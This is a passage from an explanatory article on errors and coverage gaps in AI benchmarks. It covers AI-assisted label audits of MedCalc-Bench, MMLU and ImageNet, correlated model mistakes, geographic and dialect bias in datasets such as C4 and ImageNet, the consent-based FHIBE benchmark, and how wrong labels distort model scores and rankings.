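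The method also needs most of the labels to be right, since it estimates a model's ability from how often the model matches them. It can't be fitted to items on which every model gives the same answer, so Land and Bikel first removed 1,685 of these. Most were questions that every model got right. The few that every model got "wrong" are among the most suspicious items in a benchmark, so Land and Bikel analysed those separately.

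### AI panels and the MedCalc-Bench audit

A language model can also examine an item directly, look up sources and work out the answer. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, used panels of models in this way to audit MedCalc-Bench. Each item in this benchmark contains a description of a patient and a request for a medical score, such as CURB-65, which doctors use to judge the severity of pneumonia. To produce the original labels, GPT-3.5 matched patients with scores, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts, and scripts did the arithmetic.

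The audit of the 1,047 test items had three phases:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, checked each label and the facts behind it. It did this five times per item, and the item counted as a likely error if at least four runs found a clinically meaningful problem.
2. The same model calculated each score from scratch without seeing the original label. It could answer that the score was impossible to calculate. If at least four of five runs agreed, their answer became the new label.
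3. Three physicians calculated the score for 50 items on which the old and new labels differed most. One physician handled each item, without seeing either label.

Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27 percent of the test labels are probably wrong or belong to questions that nobody could answer from the description. On the 50 disputed items, the new labels matched the physician's answer 74 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the old labels.

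The physicians' work shows that the new labels are much better where the two sets disagree most, but it doesn't confirm the 27 percent, because the 50 items were not a random sample. Five runs of one model are also a weak panel, because repeating the question removes random slips, but if Gemini has a rule wrong, it will probably get it wrong all five times. The new label differed from the physician's answer in 13 of the 50 cases, so accepting the panel's labels without review would have replaced some old errors with new ones.

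A second AI can test the first one's objections by defending the published answers. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys of 612 medical exam questions, including 60 that all twelve tested models had solved. It didn't know which questions the models had failed. Another AI reviewer then had to defend the published key against each of the auditor's 136 flags, and 125 flags were upheld. Of these, 60 were on questions where the four leading models had disagreed. The auditor considered only 4 of those 60 keys wrong and 2 outdated, and judged that the other 54 questions were ambiguous or had a second answer that was just as good. No clinician has decided these cases yet, but the flagged questions are public so that clinicians can review them.

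### The search for errors in MMLU

This work has moved from people to models, as it did for MMLU. In 2024, Gema and colleagues had people re-examine 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject, and released the result as MMLU-Redux. Reviewers first judged whether the question and its options were clear, then whether the recorded answer was right. The team estimated that 6.49 percent of MMLU's questions had some error. Of the virology questions they examined, 57 percent had errors.

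*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined where models agreed on an answer that differed from the key in MMLU-Pro, the harder successor to MMLU. All 37 models missed the same 160 of its roughly 12,000 questions, but they usually gave a variety of answers. At least 36 models chose the same non-key answer on only seven questions, and six of those had a wrong key or more than one correct option.

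Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran a similar search on MMLU itself, with fewer but newer models, in a preprint dated 1 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the answer key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other 6 remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a third option for the other.

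One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of the 63 wrong keys, so the models found 29 new ones. But MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys in the 5,406 questions, and the models unanimously rejected only those 34, so relying on unanimity would have missed the other 51. If the models catch 40 percent of all wrong keys, as they did of these 85, the 63 confirmed errors imply about 160 in the whole set, or 3 percent of the questions. This estimate is rough and covers only wrong keys, while the 6.49 percent from 2024 also includes unclear questions.

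So requiring strong models to be unanimous is precise but misses many errors. A looser rule, such as agreement among 9 of the 12, would presumably catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

### How AI judges did on different pictures

A judge that does well on one set of items may do badly on another. Guo had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, examine ImageNet pictures and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. Before relying on them, Guo required a precision of at least 0.80 and a recall of at least 0.50 on pictures that people had already relabelled. The judges passed:

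| Pictures | Wrong labels according to people | Precision of the AI judges | Recall of the AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images that passed a strict failure filter | 50% | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Random validation images | 11% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet-Hard, the part taken from ImageNet | 32% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-A | 10% | Not given | 0.07 |

The judges passed the test in the first row, but on ImageNet-A they found only one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator had found. Only one person judged those 14 labels wrong, so the exact recall is uncertain, but it is clearly far below 0.68.

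Correcting for the judges' known error rates (see the section on checking a sample) made the estimate worse. The judges rejected 4.0 percent of the labels in a larger sample from ImageNet-A. Correcting that figure with their error rates on ImageNet pictures lowered it to between 0 and 3 percent. The annotator had found 10 percent of labels to be wrong, and Volkov and colleagues, using a different method, had estimated at least 5.8 percent. The correction works only if the judges make mistakes at the same rate on both kinds of pictures, and here they evidently didn't. An auditor therefore needs some human labels from the benchmark under review.

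### Shared mistakes and memorised labels

Agreement among 12 models would be overwhelming evidence if they made their mistakes independently, but they don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time. Picking among the three wrong options at random would have given 33 percent. (Some of this agreement may itself come from wrong keys, on which good models agree because they are right.)

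Models can also learn the same mistake from the same source. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes 59 questions about documents such as EU laws in which an official correction had changed the answer. On nine of the questions, five models all gave the same version of the answer, which was the corrected one on six and the erroneous one on three. For instance, all five answered that a test for food packaging is optional, as in the text first published, although the corrected law makes it mandatory. If a benchmark's answer key had the corrected answer, all five models would wrongly dispute it. The questions were chosen because a published error existed, so shared mistakes are probably much rarer on ordinary exam questions.

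Disputed keys often survive a closer look. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a manual check of three disputed questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Only one had independent evidence of a wrong key. For *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), reviewers compared 27 keys with the documents behind the questions, such as contracts and online forums. They upheld 10, rejected 14 as invalid or insufficiently supported, and found 3 borderline. One rejected key listed user guides among the rights that a contract does not grant, but the contract explicitly grants rights to "Documentation". That wording settles the question, which no amount of agreement among models could do.

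Memorisation causes the opposite problem. A model that saw a benchmark's answers in training may repeat a wrong key instead of disputing it, so the error goes unnoticed. One such model is enough to break a panel's unanimity. Newer models are better at the questions but are also more likely to have seen the answers in training, so a stronger panel isn't always better at checking an old public benchmark.

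### When models write, check and take the same test

Ye and colleagues note that using AI systems to build the tests by which people judge AI systems is circular. In the worst case, one model writes the answers, a related model confirms them, and a third from the same family gets the top score because it reasons the way the other two do, which people might mistake for ability.

GPT-4 helped to produce MedCalc-Bench's original labels, and Gemini produced the new ones. Current models score 16 to 23 points higher with the new labels. Some of that gain could come from mistakes that current models share with Gemini, but most of it is probably real, because the new labels did much better when physicians checked them. Ye and colleagues also trained one model on the old labels and another on the new ones, and the second was 13.5 points more accurate on items that physicians had labelled.

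The same question arises for the benchmark that Arda and colleagues built for extracting metadata from papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the answers, annotators checked and corrected them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored highest. The annotators judged the draft fully correct in 83.4 percent of their ratings. People who check a draft tend to accept wording they would not have written themselves, and a related model is more likely to produce similar wording, which may have raised Sonnet 4.6's score. But the researchers had chosen Sonnet 4.5 for the drafts because it did best in a pilot, so its successor may simply be good at the task. Drafting some of the answers with another company's model would help to distinguish between these explanations.

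Two recent tests found no sign that AI judges favour models from their own family. For *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), three judges from two families graded the same answers to puzzles. No model's score changed by more than 1.6 points between judges, and no judge graded its own family more generously. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) reports the same for three judges in English and Kiswahili. These results are reassuring about grading but are weaker evidence about audits, because comparing an answer with a puzzle's known solution is easier than deciding whether the recorded solution is right, and because a mistake shared by all model families would not show up as favouritism.

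### Letting models select and people decide

The obvious remedy is to let models choose the items for review and leave the decision to people. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, did this for a benchmark of 4,917 words in context. For each word, a model has to pick the right meaning from WordNet, the database that also supplied ImageNet's class names. The procedure was:

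1. Eight variants of GPT-5.5 chose a meaning for each word. If at least six of them disputed the recorded meaning, the item went to review. This selected 363 items.
2. Three professional lexicographers examined each item separately. They didn't know which meaning was the recorded one or which the models preferred, and they could answer that no meaning fit.
3. If two of the three agreed on a meaning, it became the label. If two could not answer, or all three chose differently, the item was removed.

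The lexicographers changed 211 labels, kept 96 and removed 56 items. In one changed item, the recorded meaning of "the past week" was a period of seven days starting on a Sunday, but the text means any seven days. The 96 kept labels are the best argument for human review, because adopting the models' answers would have made all of them worse by the experts' standard. For each one, at least six of eight model variants had chosen a different meaning, but at least two experts independently chose the recorded one.

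The models still influenced the result. The lexicographers saw highlights on meanings that earlier annotators or the models had marked as plausible, though their instructions warned that a highlight was not a hint. More importantly, a label could change only if models had disputed it, so the corrections can only help models of that kind. If GPT-5.5's answer matched a wrong label, nobody reviewed it. Philippov and colleagues acknowledged this advantage and checked for its effects. GPT-5.5's family did not lead on the disputed items, which suggests the advantage was small.

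For the same reason, nobody can calculate an error rate for the whole benchmark from the 363 reviewed items. The overall error rate of *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, is also unknown, because its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently but that were marked wrong. When a capable system disagreed with the answer key but the reviewers could not prove the key wrong, they left it unchanged and documented the dispute. They applied this useful rule in about 95 cases.

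Reviewing a random sample of the items that the models did not flag would fill this gap. Philippov and colleagues kept 4,554 labels without review. If the lexicographers checked 300 of these at random and found no errors, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the error rate would be about 1 percent, or about 45 wrong labels. The lexicographers would need to see these items mixed in with the flagged ones, because reviewers may look harder for errors when they know that a model has disputed an item.

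## Whose language, places and judgements does a benchmark represent?

Correcting every label in a benchmark doesn't change whose language and surroundings the items come from. Critics usually call the resulting problems "bias", a word that covers at least three different faults:

- Coverage: some people, places or language varieties hardly appear in the items.
- Portrayal: they do appear, but in stereotyped pictures or under insulting or meaningless categories.
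- Judgement: the people who decided which labels are right lack the knowledge or standards of the people the score is about.

The remedy for a gap in a benchmark depends on what caused it. Suppose a set of wedding photographs has very few from Nigeria. If the builders never searched for any, they can collect more. But if their annotators rejected the pictures because they didn't recognise the ceremonies as weddings, collecting more won't help until someone else judges them.

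### Coverage depends on the target population

Whether a benchmark has good coverage depends on whom its score is meant to describe. A benchmark made entirely from American medical licensing questions may suit a hospital in Ohio choosing an AI system, but it suits a health ministry in Kenya much less.

*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) distinguishes source users, who wrote or judged the material, from target users, whose needs the results should inform. In the medical example, the source users wrote the exam, and the target users are the clinicians who will work with the system. The Kenyan ministry could know everything about the people who wrote the exam and still not know whether the score applies to its clinics.

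The right mix of items also depends on the benchmark's purpose. To estimate average accuracy for people worldwide, a builder needs items roughly in proportion to each country's population. To compare accuracy between groups, the builder needs enough items for every group, so small groups should have more than their proportional share.

*Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) profiles image collections by country using captions about 20 everyday subjects, such as houses, kitchens, cars and weddings. For some of these subjects, it compares the result with real-world figures on how the subject is distributed across countries.

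### American conventions in text benchmarks

Nayeem and Rafiei audited 11 text benchmarks and five large collections of captioned images. They used a program to search the text benchmarks' questions, passages and answers for spellings, dates, times and units that vary between countries. It counted "color", "April 21", "7 pm" and "miles" as American, and "colour", "21 April", "19:00" and "kilometres" as other valid forms. The American share is the fraction of all matches that are American.

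American forms were in the majority in all 11 benchmarks. Their share ranged from 62.4 percent in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, to 94.4 percent in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The picture is more mixed without spelling:

| Benchmark | Items with at least one match | American share, spelling excluded |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 7.6% | 90.5% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 25.4% | 83.3% |
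| DROP (reading comprehension) | 78.1% | 72.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 26.6% | 66.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 37.8% | 47.3% |
| MedQA | 65.9% | 44.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 18.7% | 22.5% |

American forms are the majority in all of the 11 benchmarks except those in the last three rows. Those three contain a lot of science or medicine, and American scientists also use metric units, so a kilogram in a chemistry question is weak evidence of where its author lives. Counting "7 pm" as an American form can cause the opposite error, because people in Britain and India write it too. The shares are therefore a rough guide to where the text comes from. The 94.4 percent for TruthfulQA is also based on matches in fewer than one in 13 of its items.

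These conventions do not obviously make a benchmark unfair. The spelling "color" does not stop a British reader from understanding a question, or a language model from answering it. The conventions matter more when the scoring rule depends on them.

### Correct answers that the scoring rule rejects

The DROP benchmark consists of questions about paragraphs, and a system's answer is scored by comparing it with a recorded one. Nayeem and Rafiei rewrote recorded answers with a different spelling or date order and ran both versions through DROP's official scoring program. The exact-match score fell from 100 percent for the originals to 33.3 percent for the rewritten answers.

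This test was very small. The researchers started with 23 candidate answers and excluded 11 because their original form did not earn full credit, which left 12 pairs from 11 questions. Only four of the 12 rewritten answers still counted as correct. The 95 percent interval for the drop runs from 36.4 to 92.3 points.

The 100 percent is also by design, since the test included only answers with full credit, and no AI model took part. A real model's score on DROP would fall far less, because many of the answers are numbers and a model that copies a phrase from the paragraph will usually keep its spelling. But the test shows that the program can mark a correct answer wrong because of how it is written.

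DROP also has a more lenient score that gives partial credit for shared words. The rewritten answers scored 77.2 percent on this measure. The rewritten dates lost no points, because "21 April" and "April 21" contain the same words, but the respelled answers lost 45.7 points on average.

TruthfulQA's scoring rule was more tolerant. It checks whether an answer is more similar to the correct reference answers than to the incorrect ones. On 33 rewritten answers, two of the similarity measures still gave the correct verdict 97 percent of the time. A third measure fell from 100 to 93.9 percent, which could be chance. The benchmark's builders can therefore avoid most of this problem by choosing a suitable scoring rule or by adding the other valid forms to the accepted answers.

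### Rich countries in image captions

Nayeem and Rafiei's program searched the captions and related text in the five image collections for names of countries, nationalities and major cities. It assigned a record to a country only if the evidence for that country was stronger than for any other.

The United States had the largest share of assigned records in four collections, at 13.6 to 21.2 percent. In the fifth, CC12M, Iceland was slightly ahead, probably because of repeated content or something unusual about the sources. Europe, North America and Oceania together accounted for 60.9 to 76.5 percent.

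A country's share of the captions closely followed its share of the world economy. The correlation between the logarithms of the two averaged 0.78 across the collections. Economic output explained about 61 percent of the variation between countries, while population explained only 25 percent. The researchers don't claim that wealth causes this association, though richer countries presumably have more people who post pictures and more places that tourists write about.

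The American share also depends on language. It was 8.5 percent in a sample of Wikipedia images with French, German, Spanish and Japanese text, compared with 20 percent in an English sample. But the ten largest economies still accounted for 53.5 percent of the records in the non-English sample. Adding languages therefore reduces the American share without bringing in many poorer countries, at least when the added languages are spoken in rich countries.

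These figures are based on places named in captions, which the pictures may not show. A caption that mentions Paris may belong to a photograph of a handbag. People also tend not to name their country when they write about their own kitchen. The collections serve mainly as training data, so the figures are indirect evidence about benchmarks, but a benchmark that takes its pictures from the same sources is likely to have a similar imbalance.

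### Better records of sources than of users

Two people, one of them an author of the audit, then scored the documentation of all 16 resources. For each subject, a resource got 0 points if the subject was absent, 1 if the builders only mentioned it, and 2 if they provided something others could inspect, such as a data field or a written rule.

All 16 got 2 points for identifying their source users but only 1 for target users. The builders mention a purpose or an audience, but none connects the scores to particular people or settings in a way that others can check.

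The two scorers disagreed on just one of 96 decisions, so they clearly understood the rules in the same way. However, the rules give little credit for prose. A builder who wrote "for clinicians in American hospitals" would apparently get the same single point as one who wrote "for the research community", although the first statement is far more useful. None of the 16 earned full marks, but their builders may still have thought about users.

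### Where the imbalance comes from

Much of the imbalance is already in the web text before anyone builds a benchmark from it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a collection of English web text from April 2019 for training language models. In a sample of 175,000 pages, 51.3 percent were on servers in the United States. India, which has one of the largest English-speaking populations, had only 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03 percent as many. Many websites outside the United States rent server space there, so a server's location is a poor guide to the author's, and the true gap is probably smaller.

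Search engines also influence which pictures enter a benchmark. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) cites two studies that found that most pictures in the ImageNet challenge came from Europe and the United States. Models trained on them performed poorly on pictures from elsewhere. ImageNet's builders had translated their queries into several languages, but this evidently did not prevent the imbalance. A builder who takes only the first few hundred results also gets the pictures that the search engine ranks as most relevant. In the full ImageNet database, every picture in the class "president" shows an American president.

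Filters can then remove some groups' language. C4's builders deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, which somebody had originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues had access to the text from before and after this step. They used a statistical model of American dialects, trained on 60 million located tweets, to estimate the dialect of each page:

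| Estimated dialect | Share of pages that the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Many of the deleted pages were harmless. Only 31 percent of a sample fell into largely sexual clusters, while other clusters were about science, medicine or law. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted. When the researchers read deleted pages, they found that 22 percent of those containing the word "lesbian" and 36 percent of those containing "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

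C4 would have had very little text in African American English even without the blocklist. Pages in the dialect made up 0.07 percent of the final collection and, judging from the removal rate, only about 0.11 percent before the blocklist. An earlier filter, which kept only pages that a program considered at least 99 percent likely to be English, may have removed some of these pages. Most people also write web pages in a more standard English than they use in conversation.

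C4 is a useful case because its builders' scripts let other people recover the deleted pages. Nobody else can do the same calculation for a benchmark if its builders publish only the items that passed their filters. However, C4 is old and was never a benchmark, and today's filters may work differently.

### ImageNet's categories for people

More pictures of a group are no improvement if the labels are insults. The full ImageNet database once had 2,832 classes for people, which held about 8 percent of its pictures. Like its other classes, they came from WordNet. The builders had removed every class that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive, but WordNet had not marked all of them. (The 1,000-class challenge, which most people mean by "ImageNet", has only three classes for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.)

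The problem became widely known in September 2019 through ImageNet Roulette, a website by the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford that applied these classes to visitors' photographs. The database's maintainers were already working on the problem. According to a statement from ImageNet, they had disabled downloads of the full database in January 2019.

Twelve graduate students, asked to flag every class that might cause offence, flagged 1,593. The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that 438 of these were offensive in any context and 1,155 only in some. The second group includes classes based on religion or sexual orientation, whose names are harmless words that become harmful when used to sort strangers' photographs.

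For each of the remaining 1,239 classes, the maintainers then asked whether a picture could show that someone belonged to it. They kept only 158. One rejected class was "monolingual", because no photograph can show that a person speaks only one language. Such a label is worse than an ordinary label error, because no amount of checking can settle whether it is right. The original crowd workers had still accepted pictures for such classes, presumably by guessing from appearance.

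ImageNet (2021) later announced the removal of 2,702 classes, but going from 2,832 classes to 158 means removing 2,674. Neither the announcement nor the later studies explain the difference.

Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, found many problems in the revised version. The remaining classes include "friend" and "stranger", which depend on who is looking. All the pictures under "rapper" show Black men. The revision also left 25,593 pictures from deleted classes in the database under other labels. For example, some pictures from the deleted class "lover" are now labelled "bosom".

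They conclude that nobody should assign identities to people from photographs. The argument is convincing for "stranger" and for most of the deleted classes. It seems weaker for "scuba diver", which describes equipment and an activity that anyone can see.

The revision also depended heavily on the judgement of 12 students from four countries, all in one university department. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time, and they planned to let users report further classes. ReImageNet's annotators were also a narrow group, as all of them were European.

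### Flawed tests for stereotypes

Benchmarks meant to measure bias can have the same faults. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four benchmarks that use pairs of sentences to test for stereotypes. People wrote these sentences for the purpose, so the flaws did not come from web scraping.

StereoSet, one of the four, measures how often a language model assigns a higher probability to a stereotype than to its opposite. The ideal score is 50 percent. One of its tests opens with the misspelled sentence "I really like Norweigan salmon." The model then chooses between an exchange student who starred in art shows and one who starred on the football team. The benchmark's records list this as a test about race. It is hard to see what a model's choice would reveal, or which choice would be better.

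Blodgett and colleagues listed such flaws and looked for them in a sample of about 100 tests from each benchmark. At most 6 percent of the sampled tests were free of flaws in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which crowd workers wrote, compared with 22 to 58 percent in WinoBias and Winogender, which researchers wrote.

The list includes spelling mistakes that may hardly affect a model, but even when Blodgett and colleagues ignored spelling, grammar and similar slips, no more than 10 percent of the tests in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs passed. The more serious flaws concern meaning. For example, one pair compares a caring mother with a mean one, but a test for the harmful belief that women are naturally suited to childcare would have to compare mothers with fathers.

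It is also unclear which stereotypes these benchmarks cover, because their builders hardly analysed this. The benchmarks rely on American crowd workers or job statistics, yet people use them to test models trained on English from around the world. A good score might mean that a model avoids some stereotypes familiar to Americans, but it is little evidence that the model avoids stereotypes that groups in Nigeria or India hold about each other, which the crowd workers probably didn't know.

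### The difficulty of recording who people are

To find out how many older women a set of photographs shows, someone has to record each person's age and gender. Web photographs seldom come with this information.

Yang and colleagues describe a study that used AI models to estimate the age and gender of people in the ImageNet challenge and found that males aged 15 to 29 were the largest group. The researchers who ran that study noted that the models may have had biases of their own, so the estimate could misrepresent the share of people in each group.

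Yang and colleagues instead had human annotators record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in the remaining ImageNet classes. The researchers considered the results good enough for approximate totals but decided against publishing labels for individuals, because an annotator's impression of someone's gender may not match the person's identity. They planned a website where users could request pictures with a chosen demographic mix without seeing those labels.

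Text raises the same difficulty. Dodge and colleagues measured dialect because they thought it infeasible and ethically questionable to determine who had written each page. Their 42 percent figure therefore describes pages in a certain dialect of English and leaves out pages that Black authors wrote in standard English.

Asking people directly about their ancestry or disability gives better information, but a public file that links their answers to their faces could help someone identify or target them. Benchmark builders have to choose between measuring coverage badly, collecting sensitive data, and not measuring coverage.

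### FHIBE, an image benchmark based on consent

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE, a benchmark for which Sony AI collected 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas. The people photographed agreed to this use, received payment and can withdraw their pictures at any time. They reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry. The team also asked about disability and pregnancy but published only totals for these. Annotators could disclose their background, and each annotation includes its annotator's anonymous number, so users can investigate whose judgement it was.

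The detail is useful when two benchmarks disagree. Programs that detect people in photographs did better on darker skin in FHIBE but better on lighter skin in FACET, which isn't based on consent. Xiang and colleagues found that one program's accuracy depended on how much of the body was visible. When most of the body was visible, accuracy didn't differ significantly by skin tone. A developer who had only the skin-tone figures might have collected more pictures of one group, when the program's weakness was in detecting people whose bodies were partly hidden.

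The team paid about $308,500 for 28,703 photographs and then rejected nearly two-thirds of them, mostly because of quality problems, faulty consent forms or signs of fraud. That comes to about $30 for each photograph in the benchmark. At this price, 50,000 photographs, the size of ImageNet's validation set, would cost about $1.5 million. The team also spent about $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and the data platform, not counting the researchers' time.

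Consent didn't solve every problem of coverage either:

- Participants had to be adults and pass a short English test, because the consent forms were in English.
- Africa supplied 44.7 percent of the pictures and Europe 4.4 percent. This helps with comparisons between groups, but an average over all the pictures would not describe the world's population.
- Low-income countries supplied only 0.3 percent.
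- The pictures are less varied than those in web-derived sets. People tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame, which probably makes many tasks easier.

Fraud was also a problem. The team removed 3,848 pictures because the person who submitted them might not be the person shown. They then searched the web for pictures of 400 of the remaining participants, chosen at random, and found pictures of 14 of them (3.5 percent). Some of the 14 may have been genuine, since people also post their own photographs online. The companies that gathered the pictures paid more for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people. This is a sensible way to improve coverage, but it also rewards people who pretend to belong to those groups.

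### How precise is a score for a small group?

Suppose a benchmark has 30 items about a certain group, and a model gets 18 of them right. Its accuracy is 60 percent. The usual 95 percent margin is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{30}}\approx0.175$$

The margin of error is therefore about 18 points either way, so the model's true accuracy on items of this kind could be from about 42 to 78 percent (42 to 75 percent using the Wilson interval). If the model gets 24 of 30 items right for another group, the gap between the groups is 20 points, but the margin of error for the gap is about 23 points, so the model may be equally accurate for both. A builder would need about 370 items for one group to bring its margin down to 5 points.

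Small groups are common once an audit combines several characteristics. FHIBE has 1,234 combinations of age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, and the median combination has nine pictures. Those nine may show only one or two people, so they contain less information than pictures of nine different people would. Xiang and colleagues compared only groups with at least ten people and set a stricter standard of evidence because they made so many comparisons.

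Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns against judging every group by one fixed threshold, such as a 10-point gap, because it produces false alarms in small groups and misses real but smaller differences in large ones. Ferrara recommends stating the smallest difference that an audit could detect for each group. Readers need this figure because, with 30 items per group, a finding of "no significant difference" is very weak reassurance.

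### What disclosure can change

Nayeem and Rafiei propose a checklist for builders that covers the source users, the target users, the annotators, the language conventions, the treatment of valid alternative answers, and any data on where the items came from. A completed checklist would help people decide how far to trust a score. For example, the Kenyan health ministry could see that a medical benchmark contains only American questions and commission its own test. Reviewers could ask authors to narrow a claim about "medical knowledge". Another team could see which countries were missing and collect items from them.

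Disclosure doesn't change the benchmark itself, so a model that scores 80 percent before it will score 80 percent afterwards. Giving some groups more weight in the total score can help if they have enough items, but not if they have none. Someone still has to collect the missing material and find people qualified to judge it, and FHIBE gives an idea of the cost.

Even a published correction may have little effect. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 image models trained on versions of the full ImageNet database. Twenty were newer than the revised database, but only one used it. Another 24 used the 2011 version, which ImageNet's site no longer offered, and most of the rest used Google's or Microsoft's own copies. Developers who want to compare a new model with an older one have a good reason to keep using the old data, whatever its maintainers have disclosed about it.

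## How do wrong labels and uneven coverage change scores and rankings?

A model can earn a point on a benchmark in two ways. It can answer a correctly labelled item correctly, or it can give the same wrong answer as a wrong label. Let e be the share of items with wrong labels, a the model's accuracy on the correctly labelled items, and m the share of wrong labels that its answers match. Its score s is then:

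$$s=(1-e)\,a+e\,m$$

Suppose 10 percent of a benchmark's labels are wrong, and two models take the test:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on correctly labelled items (a) | 98% | 95% |
| Agreement with wrong labels (m) | 10% | 60% |
| Points from correctly labelled items, 0.9 × a | 88.2 | 85.5 |
| Points from wrong labels, 0.1 × m | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Score | 89.2% | 91.5% |

Model A is better at the task, but Model B ranks higher because it loses 2.7 points to A on the correctly labeled items and gains 5 on the mislabeled ones. For these two models, B overtakes A once more than about 5.7 percent of the labels are wrong.

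If a fraction e of a benchmark's labels is wrong, a model that answers every item correctly scores 1 − e, which is 90 percent when e is 10 percent. Any score above 1 − e therefore includes some matches with wrong labels.

The effect on scores depends heavily on m. If the wrong labels are random typing errors in long numerical answers, hardly any model will match them, so m is small. But m can be large if the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn, or if there are only two possible answers.

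### ImageNet scores with corrected labels

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on ImageNet's validation images against both the original and corrected labels. They left out the 1,886 pictures that show none of the 1,000 classes.

| Model | Type | Original labels (rank) | Corrected labels (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.33% (1) | 91.38% (1) |
| EffNet-L2 | Supervised | 89.82% (2) | 90.52% (2) |
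| EffNetV2 | Supervised | 87.07% (3) | 88.23% (5) |
| SigLIP2-g | Vision-language | 86.74% (4) | 88.99% (3) |
| DINOv3 | Supervised | 86.49% (5) | 87.69% (7) |
| SigLIP2 | Vision-language | 85.82% (6) | 88.43% (4) |
| SigLIP | Vision-language | 84.87% (7) | 87.86% (6) |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.54% (8) | 77.64% (8) |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 70.95% (9) | 77.04% (9) |
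| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language model | 69.48% (10) | 74.87% (10) |

The supervised models, which were trained on ImageNet's own labels, gained at most 1.2 points, while the multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, gained 5 to 6.

Some of these gains come from more lenient scoring, because the corrected labels list every valid class and a model gets credit for naming any of them. GPT-5.4 got about 2,450 more pictures right under the corrected labels, but it named a correct class on only about 1,830 of the pictures whose original label was wrong. At least a quarter of its gain must therefore come from pictures whose original label was right but incomplete.

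EVA-02's total rose by only about 24 pictures, even though it named a correct class on about 1,400 of the 4,150 pictures that had a wrong original label and at least one correct class. It must therefore have lost credit on at least 1,370 pictures where it had matched the wrong label, so its m is at least 33 percent. Picking one of 1,000 classes at random would give an m of 0.1 percent.

A flawless classifier that never matched a wrong label would score at most 91.4 percent on these pictures when graded against the original labels. EVA-02 scored 91.33 percent, although it misclassified about 3 percent of the correctly labelled pictures, because the points it gained by matching wrong labels almost exactly made up for those errors. It probably matched wrong labels because the training labels came from much the same procedure as the validation labels, so a model that learns from the training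 labels will reproduce some of the mistakes in the validation labels.

### A reward model that agrees with wrong labels

Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model that scores highly on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, agreed with 78 percent of the labels flagged as wrong, compared with 38 percent for its peers. Land and Bikel found this pattern on preference benchmarks, where a model picks the best of two or more responses. On multiple-choice questions with factual answers, reward models did not agree with wrong labels unusually often.

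If 5 percent of a benchmark's labels are wrong and two models are equally accurate on the rest, the model that matches the wrong labels 40 percentage points more often will score 2 points higher (0.05 × 40).

Contamination is one possible cause, and over-optimisation is another. Developers may train several versions of a model and keep the one that scores highest on a public benchmark. This favours versions that happen to share the benchmark's mistakes, even if none of them has seen the test items.

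### Small gaps on the BIRD leaderboard

Only 1 to 3 points separate the top systems on the public leaderboard for BIRD, the benchmark for turning questions into database queries. Zhou and colleagues asked whether gaps that small reflect real differences between the systems when about 37 percent of the recorded answers are faulty.

They started from the 1,534 tasks in the development set, of which an estimated 564 are faulty. Correcting one task can change the gap between two systems by at most two tasks, if one system gains a point and the other loses one. They assumed that all 564 corrections change the gap by that much, each in a random direction. Random changes largely cancel out, so their total grows with the square root of their number:

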